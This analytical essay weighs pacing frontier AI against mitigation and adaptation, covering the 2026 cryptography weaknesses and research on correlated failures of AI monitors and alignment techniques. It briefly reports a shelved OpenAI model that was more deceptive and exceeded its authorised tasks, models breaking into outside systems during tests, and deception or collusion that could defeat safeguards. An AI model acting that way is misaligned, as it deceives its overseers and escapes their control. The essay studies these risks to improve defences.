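In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They say competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down.

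The letter asks for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, so it would not itself prevent anything. It would also require little sacrifice. Danny Sawyer, a signatory from Google, thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who didn't sign, has said that a slower pace may be necessary to give society time to "harden". On that view, slowing down is valuable partly because it allows mitigation.

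In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation for frontier AI companies. They would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit it to outside tests, and give resident evaluators access like an employee's. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that regulators could block training or internal use as well as release. This matters because models have broken into outside systems during tests, before release. The law would also bar a much more capable model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and block models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

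The waiting period would give people time to study a model before it could speed up the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He wants companies to stop instead of slowing down. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and only the longer waits come close to adding that much time.

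Even the longer waits might not be enough, because they slow research without stopping it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, a wait that removed all such help would delay progress by about half the length of the wait, so six long waits would delay it by 6 to 9 months in total. The delay would grow as AI took over more of the research.

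Pacing mostly uses up time, not public money, so it hardly competes with DNA screening for the agency's 30 million dollars. But delay can lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A country that slows down can also lose its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of 6 to 9 months that China didn't match could use up most or all of that lead. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason, and wants controls on chip exports alongside the new rules.

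Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay helped the company put more people to work on security and monitoring, and that they have repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in the company's own systems. This is the clearest sign so far of what extra time can achieve, although a count of fixed issues doesn't measure how much the risk fell.

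OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows a preventive test working. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September after finding it more deceptive than its predecessor and more prone to exceed its authorised tasks. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI gave up a product that had become better at finishing complex tasks. The decision prevented harm from the model in customers' hands, but the danger remained inside the company, where OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

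### Prevention that has to hold everywhere

One company's restraint does little if others show none. Suppose that each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance a year of letting a dangerous system loose. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6%, and if one developer eliminated its own risk, that would fall only to 8.6%. Amodei includes compulsory rules in his outline for this reason. But companies may be able to comply with rules without becoming safer. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

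Capabilities also spread beyond the companies that a law can reach. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of American models. Anyone with the weights can run the model without its developer's monitoring or waiting periods. Better security at the companies is a form of prevention and would help. But the advantage of prevention shrinks as more groups acquire dangerous capabilities, and pacing can only delay that.

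Strong preventive rules also concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. Altman similarly says in CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* that a slowdown must not feel like regulatory capture or collusion among the laboratories. Rules can limit this power by narrowing the conditions for using it. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development only over an "imminent catastrophic risk". But if an event spreads in hours, a regulator who waits until the risk is imminent may act too late.

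Le Pogam also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, which can be a serious flaw or an advantage, depending on the harm. If all ten developers relied on one regulator whose tests had a 1% chance a year of missing a danger, they would all fail together, but the yearly chance of any failure would be 1%. If each developer instead relied on independent tests with the same 1% chance, it would be 9.6%. The shared regulator is therefore much safer when a single failure can cause a catastrophe. It may be worse for smaller harms, because ten failures at once are harder to recover from than ten spread over the years.

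If companies treated the regulator's approval as a replacement for their own checks, a dangerous model would have to pass only one layer of review instead of two.

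## The case for putting mitigation first

Pacing AI development delays dangerous capabilities but doesn't stop them from spreading. A planner who expects these capabilities to reach people who would misuse them has a reason to spend more of the budget on limiting the resulting harm.

Falling costs are one reason to expect this. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. The paper also cites an estimate that 29 organisations have since trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did.

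### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Safeguards on the models themselves, such as filters and limits on access, become less effective as the number of developers grows. Some developers leave them out to make a better product, and anyone who has a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. Weights also leak, as when Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. Safeguards block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to people fighting disease.

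Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more effort to go into adaptation, which takes AI capabilities and their spread as given and changes the rest of society so that those capabilities do less harm. They trace harm from the development of an AI capability through its spread, harmful use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three of these steps. Avoidance makes harmful use rarer, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does.

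Whether these measures count as mitigation depends on what the event is, as with DNA screening. In the argument for adaptation, the event is a dangerous capability reaching people who would misuse it, so all three measures count as mitigation. If the event were the initial harm, only remedy would count.

One of their examples is spear phishing, sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person. A criminal uses AI to write the messages, gets into an arms manufacturer's computers and sells weapon designs to a foreign state. The manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find (avoidance). It could also train employees to recognise such messages and let only a few people open the most sensitive files (defence), or keep false documents on its servers so that the buyer could not trust what it bought (remedy).

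Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals launch 200 such campaigns a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs 500 million dollars. The expected loss is 2 billion dollars a year. If avoidance cuts the number of campaigns by a quarter, defence halves the success rate, and remedy cuts the damage from each success by 40%, the expected loss falls to 450 million. If better AI then tripled the number of campaigns, the expected loss would rise to 1.35 billion, compared with 6 billion without adaptation.

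Societies also have to keep adapting as capabilities change. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account of the same framework, describes a three-step cycle of assessing the risks, finding suitable responses and putting them into practice at scale. For phishing, that could mean testing how convincing a new model's messages are, building a better spam filter and getting email providers to install it. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to carry out this cycle, a broader meaning than the ability to recover after response has failed.

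The historical parallel is road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. Road safety shows that a society can keep a dangerous technology and make it much safer, but the improvement took decades, and no single car crash could kill millions of people.

Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation to complement safeguards on models, not replace them. They compare this with climate policy, where the OECD estimates that about 27% of spending goes to adaptation. This figure describes current spending and does not show what the share should be, but it suggests that even strong support for adaptation can leave most of the money with prevention.

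### Resilience instead of restriction

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part, and say that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". If resilience is as neglected as they say, diminishing returns strengthen their case, because the easiest improvements are still available.

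Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued for building resilience rather than tightly controlling who may have advanced AI. In their view, most harm comes from how people deploy AI, and deployment can go no faster than organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads in the same way, society will have time to respond to problems as they appear, as financial regulators did by adding curbs on trading after the sudden market crash of 2010. Drastic restrictions would then do more harm than good, for example by increasing inequality.

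In the 2026 version, Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to test regularly whether AI can automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues still see human and organisational change as the main limit on AI's effects. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe.

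But slow institutions also delay defences. A hospital may take years to approve new software, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that arise when institutions adopt AI, such as bad automated decisions, and weaker for misuse. It is weakest where AI is improving fastest. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. Code-breaking is a task with easily checked answers.

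### Adaptation buffers

An adaptation buffer is the period between the first demonstration of an AI capability and when it becomes widely accessible. The Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Helen Toner* describes this as time that society needs to build resilience against misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls making the most of these buffers "more realistic and less authoritarian" than trying to keep capabilities out of the wrong hands altogether.

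The length of the buffer depends on how the capability spreads. If the cost of training falls tenfold every two years, as it did after GPT-3, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $1 million in four years. Amodei thinks American companies lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, so a rival developer could shorten the buffer to that length. Theft of the model could end it immediately.

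Suppose the buffer is one year and society needs three years to adapt, so people are exposed for two years. Doubling the buffer, perhaps by restricting access to the model, would cut the exposure to one year, while halving the time needed to adapt would cut it to six months. A society that learns to adapt faster also keeps that advantage when the next capability arrives, whereas developers have to restrict access again for each new model.

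The buffer is useful only to people who know it has started. If a laboratory keeps a dangerous capability secret, the buffer may run out before anyone outside begins to prepare.

### A hedge against common causes

The strongest argument for mitigation is that AI risks are correlated. General mitigation works whichever route harm takes, while many preventive measures work against only one. Outbreak detection helps against both natural and deliberate epidemics. Backups restore files lost to criminals, a stray AI agent or a faulty update, and rapid patching closes a software flaw regardless of who found it.

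Even weak mitigation can therefore reduce expected loss more than another good layer of prevention. When the three safeguards in the beta-factor example all fail, the reason is usually a common cause. A fourth safeguard exposed to that cause would reduce expected loss by only about 6%, whereas a detection system that cut the harm from these failures by 20% would reduce it by 20%, as long as the common cause didn't disable that system too.

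General mitigation also helps when it is unclear which risk will occur. Suppose an agency expects an attack by one of five routes but can't tell which. It can block one route, preventing 90% of the harm if it chooses correctly, or buy general mitigation that prevents 30% of the harm from any route. If the agency has to guess, blocking one route prevents 18% of the harm on average, so mitigation is better. Blocking is better only if the agency has more than a one in three chance of picking the right route.

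General mitigation can have common causes of failure too, though. A device usually checks an update's digital signature before installing it, to make sure that the update is genuine. If attackers could forge the signature, they could use rapid patching to install malicious software.

### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

That possibility became less remote in December 2026. Much of the internet's security depends on a few mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A fast way to solve one of them would weaken all the systems that rely on that problem, no matter who built them.

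In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and should withstand future quantum computers. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

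The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had learned of the findings months earlier. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) repeats an earlier New York Times report that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to do so. Both companies appear to have continued their tests, but they say they have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models.

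The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but not slower research. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that nobody can contain mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. She also argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

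Pausing the research and restricting the findings are prevention, since they aim to keep a working attack away from people who would use it. Replacing the weak systems is mitigation, because it limits what such people could read or forge. The agencies are also pushing for replacement. On 2 December NSA (2026) told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement, NSA and two other US agencies call for systems that can cope with the "inevitable widespread use" of advanced AI, including by criminals and adversaries.

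To see how the measures interact, suppose an adversary has a 5% chance each year of discovering an attack independently. If the companies look for weaknesses, suppose thieves also have a 5% chance each year of stealing an attack from them, or 2.5% with better security. The dates come from real timetables. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the British target for large organisations as 2035, about nine years away. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that an executive order moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, about four years away.

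| What the companies do | Years until systems are replaced | Chance that an adversary gets an attack first |
|---|---|---|
| Never look for weaknesses | 9 | 37% |
| Look, with better security, but replacement stays slow | 9 | 50% |
| Look, with ordinary security, and replacement speeds up | 4 | 34% |
| Look, with better security, and replacement speeds up | 4 | 26% |
| Look, then stop before there is anything to steal | 4 | 19% |

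On these figures, looking for weaknesses makes people safer only if it speeds up replacement. In reality, the findings can't fully explain the earlier deadline, because President Trump signed the order in June, before the public warning.

The last row supports the NSA's request more than Goldwasser's argument would suggest. Once the companies have shown that a code is weak, defenders know to replace it. Working out a full attack helps them little and creates something that could be stolen. The row's assumptions are optimistic, though, because thieves could steal the initial findings too.

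Research on the replacements is more valuable. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate result about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. Outside experts found no practical attack, but Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run, according to Free Press Journal. If everyone moves to lattices, a flaw in them would become the next common cause of failure. A sensible pause might therefore cover attacks on the old codes but not tests of the new ones.

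The same concern favours mitigation that doesn't depend on any one code. Free Press Journal reports advice to use hybrid schemes, which combine several systems so that an attacker must break them all. The other general mitigation is cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes agility as the real measure of readiness, ahead of faith in any single algorithm. The NSA asks buyers to choose equipment with spare memory and processing power for future algorithms, so they pay for agility years before they need it.

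Secrecy about which algorithms are weak makes them harder to replace. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST, the US body that sets civilian cryptography standards, has not named them, leaving other experts to guess. He worries that people will panic and rush to upgrade, which would cost more than a planned upgrade and could take important systems down. The companies therefore face a trade-off, because details that would help defenders decide what to replace first could also help attackers decide what to study.

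Replacing encryption also comes too late for some information. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. New encryption won't protect those copies, so the only remaining safeguard for that data is to keep attackers from obtaining a way to break the old encryption.

### Harms that nobody can absorb

The copied data is a small example of the larger objection that some harm is permanent. The case for mitigation weakens as more of the total risk comes from such harm. Someone who worries mainly about fraud, break-ins and ordinary epidemics can reasonably spend more on mitigation than someone who worries mainly about a hostile AI system.

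### Who pays for mitigation

A few companies can install filters, but thousands of organisations have to replace their encryption or keep backups. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new encryption standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A security executive quoted in Free Press Journal warns that critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources may struggle to move fast enough.

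Many organisations also have too little financial reason to upgrade. Suppose an upgrade costs a hospital 1 million dollars, saves it 600,000 in expected losses and saves the organisations connected to it another 800,000. Society would gain from the upgrade, but the hospital would lose 400,000 by buying it, so a government would have to subsidise or require it.

The agency with 30 million dollars could not subsidise much, since even 10 million dollars shared among 5,000 hospitals would give each only 2,000 dollars. It would do better to buy things that many organisations can share, such as disease surveillance or free tools for finding outdated encryption.

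Mitigation can be worth having even when it is incomplete, whereas a criminal can get past incomplete prevention by switching to a less secure AI model. If nine out of ten hospitals have working backups, an attack that spreads indiscriminately will cripple only one in ten. The advantage is smaller when attackers choose their targets, because they can look for the hospitals without backups.

### Moral hazard

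Mitigation may also encourage people to take more risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. If a measure cuts the damage from each event by 20% but makes events 25% more likely, the expected damage stays the same. A measure that halves the damage from each event would have to make events twice as likely to cancel its benefit.

The effect matters more when some events can't be mitigated. Suppose society expects to lose 10 billion dollars a year to events it can mitigate and another 10 billion to rarer ones it can't. A measure cuts the damage from the first kind by 40%, but AI companies respond by taking risks that make both kinds 25% more likely. Expected losses become 7.5 billion from the first kind and 12.5 billion from the second. The total is still 20 billion, but more of it now comes from the worst events.

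How likely protection is to encourage risk-taking depends on who benefits from it. A stockpile of antivirals mainly protects the public, so it does little to change an AI company's own losses, but it could make regulators more willing to approve a dangerous model. Bernardi and colleagues see it as an advantage of adaptation that society could allow more open development of AI, so some extra risk-taking is intended.

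Road safety offers some reassurance that mitigation need not encourage enough risk-taking to cancel its benefits. Deaths fell even if seatbelts and airbags led drivers to take more risks, though speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving also helped. But drivers who speed risk their own lives, whereas most of the damage an AI company causes can fall on others.

If mitigation makes AI companies less careful, the choice of who pays for it can reduce the problem. Bernardi and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a compensation scheme for victims. Taxpayer funding would shield the companies from the cost of their mistakes. Charging the companies, and charging more to those with worse safety records, would give them a reason to be careful.

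## How strongly AI failures are correlated

A new kind of safeguard, or a response that works whatever caused the failure, is most useful when the existing safeguards tend to fail together. There is little direct evidence of how often AI safeguards fail together. Researchers have mostly studied whether different AI models make the same mistakes, which matters because many safeguards are AI models that check other models' output.

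### Models that give the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, using results from two public leaderboards. On Stanford University's HELM, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, pairs of models matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had guessed among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time. Guessing would have given 13% there, because most of the questions have ten options.

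Two models matched more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture, the basic design of the network. On Hugging Face, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to the match rate and a shared architecture about 8. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair on HELM, from Google and the start-up Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. If an agency buys its filters from several leading companies, they may therefore be less independent than it expects.

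This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows how similar their mistakes are but not how often both models fail on the same question. Two filters in a row let a dangerous request through whenever both miss it, even if they misread it in different ways. Similar mistakes matter more when one model grades another's work, because a grader that would have given the same wrong answer accepts it as correct. In the study, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

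Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure both kinds of similarity at once. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and otherwise unrelated, will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

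If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ would be 0.5. The full version counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models were more alike.

They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after allowing for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger model from Meta as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the test,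 the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Meta's model 51%.

When a stronger model learned from a weaker one's answers, it also improved more on tasks where the two had initially differed. All of these findings are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse. Multiple-choice tests are also very different from the work of a monitor that reads an agent's actions.

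Kim and colleagues simulated a job market, which is closer to a real case of joint failure. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, all of them would reject a given applicant with probability $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% of applicants got no interview, about the share expected with only five or six firms choosing independently. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none.

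Some of those applicants were unsuitable, so rejecting them was not an error. The simulation also gives a reason not to pursue diversity for its own sake. The firms hired best, measured against human ratings, when they used the latest model from each of five companies. Those models agreed with one another more than a random mix did, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

### What ten copies are worth

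In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Meta model trade in a simulated prediction market, where traders buy shares in the answer they think is right and the price serves as the group's forecast. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The copies' errors had an average correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by the effective-number formula. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2%). Using 5, 20 or 40 copies made no clear difference.

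Mixing models made errors less correlated. In separate runs with four families of small models, the errors of two copies of one model had a correlation of 0.68, and those of two different models 0.40. At a correlation of 0.40, ten different models would be equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that above 2.5.

If the same figures held for monitors that each miss 10% of attacks, adding a second copy of the same monitor would cut misses to about 7%. Adding a monitor built on a different model would cut them to 4.6%, and adding one whose errors were independent would cut them to 1%. Using different models is therefore worthwhile, but it achieves only about 60% of the reduction in misses that independence would.

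Begin and colleagues also found that one cause is preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer that raters liked. They compared versions of the same model from before and after this training, and found that it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger. Companies use preference training partly to make models safer, but if the result holds for the leading models, the training also makes a group of them less diverse. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without lowering accuracy.

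The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions. This may inflate every correlation, because all the models learned from text containing them. The largest model in the study was also much smaller than the best commercial ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three commercial models, all now old: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Between pairs of models, the errors had correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range of correlations between human forecasters.

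The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions, or 27%, on which all three models were nearly certain and right. Leaving them out changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78, so exposure in training doesn't seem to explain the correlation, though the flag misses questions that only one or two of the models had seen.

The choice of error measure is a more serious problem. If two forecasters both say 70% and the event doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7. Two ideal forecasters who always gave the same correct probability would therefore have a correlation of 1, despite making no errors of judgement. Part of the 0.77 comes from outcomes that would have surprised any competent forecaster. The human figures come from an earlier study and may not be comparable. A correlation between errors of judgement would be lower, but the study doesn't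 show by how much.

Spiro also asked whether people share the models' errors. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasters and the models overestimated the chance of events in largely the same subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. Five data points are very few, and the similarity disappeared in later questions. If the similarity is real, the models learned their errors from human writing, and a human reviewer of a model's work is a less independent safeguard than they seem. Spiro found no sign that the forecasters had begun to copy the models, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

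### Hard questions or shared flaws

Two AI models may fail together because they share a flaw or because the question is hard. In the two-regime model, the failures of safeguards with no shared flaw had a correlation of 0.25 because all the safeguards failed more often in bad conditions. Hard questions can have the same effect on AI models.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this matters. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so the challenge comes partly from inside. They reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

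$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. Only agreement beyond what this formula predicts counts as excess. On HELM most of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative, but on Hugging Face some remained. The models there clustered by developer and family rather than by strengths in subjects such as mathematics or reading.

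The method can also hide similarity between models, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors looked almost independent. When they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. With only similar models to compare, the method had counted questions that exposed their shared weaknesses as hard questions. Jo and colleagues got the same result with 40 income-predicting programs of one type, which looked unrelated until other types were added.

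Jo and colleagues also prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable. If the questions are described in enough detail, any pattern of right and wrong answers could have come from models whose answers are independent on each question. Scores alone therefore can't show whether models share flaws. Someone has to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement to expect, and they recommend trying several reasonable baselines and investigating when the results differ.

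The challenge matters less to a buyer of safeguards than it might seem, because the joint failures in these studies are real whatever their cause. Attacks that are hard for every filter to catch still get past several filters together more often than they would if the filters failed independently. But the cause affects what the agency should buy. If difficulty explains most of the agreement, as in the two-regime model, the agency should buy more or better filters of the kind it has. If shared flaws explain most of it, as in the beta-factor model, it should buy a different kind of safeguard.

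### Whether training can make models fail separately

Companies that train on the same data might still be able to make their models fail on different cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study theoretically whether a single dataset can be used to train several accurate classifiers that rarely all fail on the same case. They distinguish two sources of failure.

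Shared training data is one source of correlation. Suppose a kind of case makes up a share $p$ of the population, and a dataset holds $1/p$ examples, enough to include one such case on average. About 37% of the time, it will contain none. Every model trained on it may then get those cases wrong, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 6.9 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method avoids this need for more data. In this example only the total amount of data matters. The chance that five companies' separate datasets all lack the rare case is the same as the chance that one pooled dataset five times the size lacks it. Sharing data does harm if it leads people to collect less in total.

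The other source is chance within the training process, such as the random starting point. Training again on the same data can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that are replicable, meaning that with the same random choices they give the same result on most datasets. If a single model fails on a case with probability $q$, and the method gives a different answer on a new dataset with probability at most $\rho$, then for most datasets all $k$ models fail together with probability at most

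$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, five models would all fail at most 0.24% of the time. But that guarantee covers only 90% of datasets. On the other 10%, all five could fail, so the overall guarantee is no better than the 10% failure rate of one model. A smaller $\rho$ gives a better guarantee but needs far more data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it is usually more efficient to train each model on its own data. Even when the total amount of data is fixed, the chance that two weaker models trained on separate halves both fail is often lower than the chance that one model trained on all of it fails.

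These theorems apply to programs that sort cases into two classes, and large language models may behave differently. Still, they suggest that a developer of filters should check whether two filters were trained on attack examples from different sources. This matters more than whether the filters come from different companies or use different network designs.

### Alignment techniques that share weaknesses

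Dung and Mai also try to work out where real techniques fall between the extremes of their hypothetical example, in which ten techniques all fail together either one time in ten billion or one time in ten. They consider seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that could make them fail.

Three of the techniques need little extra work because they fit into the way companies already train models. Training on human feedback rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. Training on AI feedback replaces the human raters with a model that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's answers to teach a stronger model. The other four differ more from current practice. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters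 them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and the next system learns from the combined result.

The table gives their judgement of whether each condition could defeat each technique. "Costly" means that developers may reject the technique because it is expensive or reduces performance. "Mixed" marks entries where the 2025 preprint's text contradicts its table. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many other areas.

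| Technique | Costly | Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Early deception by the model | Collusion between AI systems | Emergent misalignment | Output as hard to check as to produce | Bad behaviour in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
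| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Mixed | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Mixed | Mixed | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses, and the last two have exactly the same weaknesses. Suppose that each of the seven conditions behind these weaknesses has an independent 5% chance of arising and defeats every technique exposed to it. Human feedback then fails 23% of the time, and so does a combination of all three techniques, because whatever defeats human feedback also defeats the other two. Representation engineering alone fails about 10% of the time. Adding debate, which on its own fails as often as human feedback, lowers this to about 6%. Most of the remaining risk comes from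 bad behaviour in new situations, which defeats both techniques.

Dung and Mai recommend research on that combination, but concede that nobody knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two are compatible. They also suggest that publicly funded projects develop the costly techniques, since a company that used them could fall behind its rivals. The agency with 30 million dollars is in a better position than a laboratory to fund a safeguard chosen because it fails independently of others.

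The table is based on reasoned judgement rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. "Yes" means only that the condition creates a real chance of failure, so the 5% example overstates how completely the techniques fail together. The mixed entries also matter, because Scientist AI and iterated amplification appear to have the fewest weaknesses in the table, but Dung and Mai write that a deceptive model or collusion could defeat iterated amplification and that very capable systems could defeat Scientist AI. Their July 2026 version still compares seven techniques with seven conditions. The comparison leaves out monitoring, testing and governance, which they consider promising layers because they work so differently from the seven techniques.

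One finding on real safeguards also suggests that failures are correlated. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Goel and colleagues cite later work that found the two to be functionally similar. Counting them as two separate layers would therefore overstate how diversified a portfolio is.

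### The break-ins during tests

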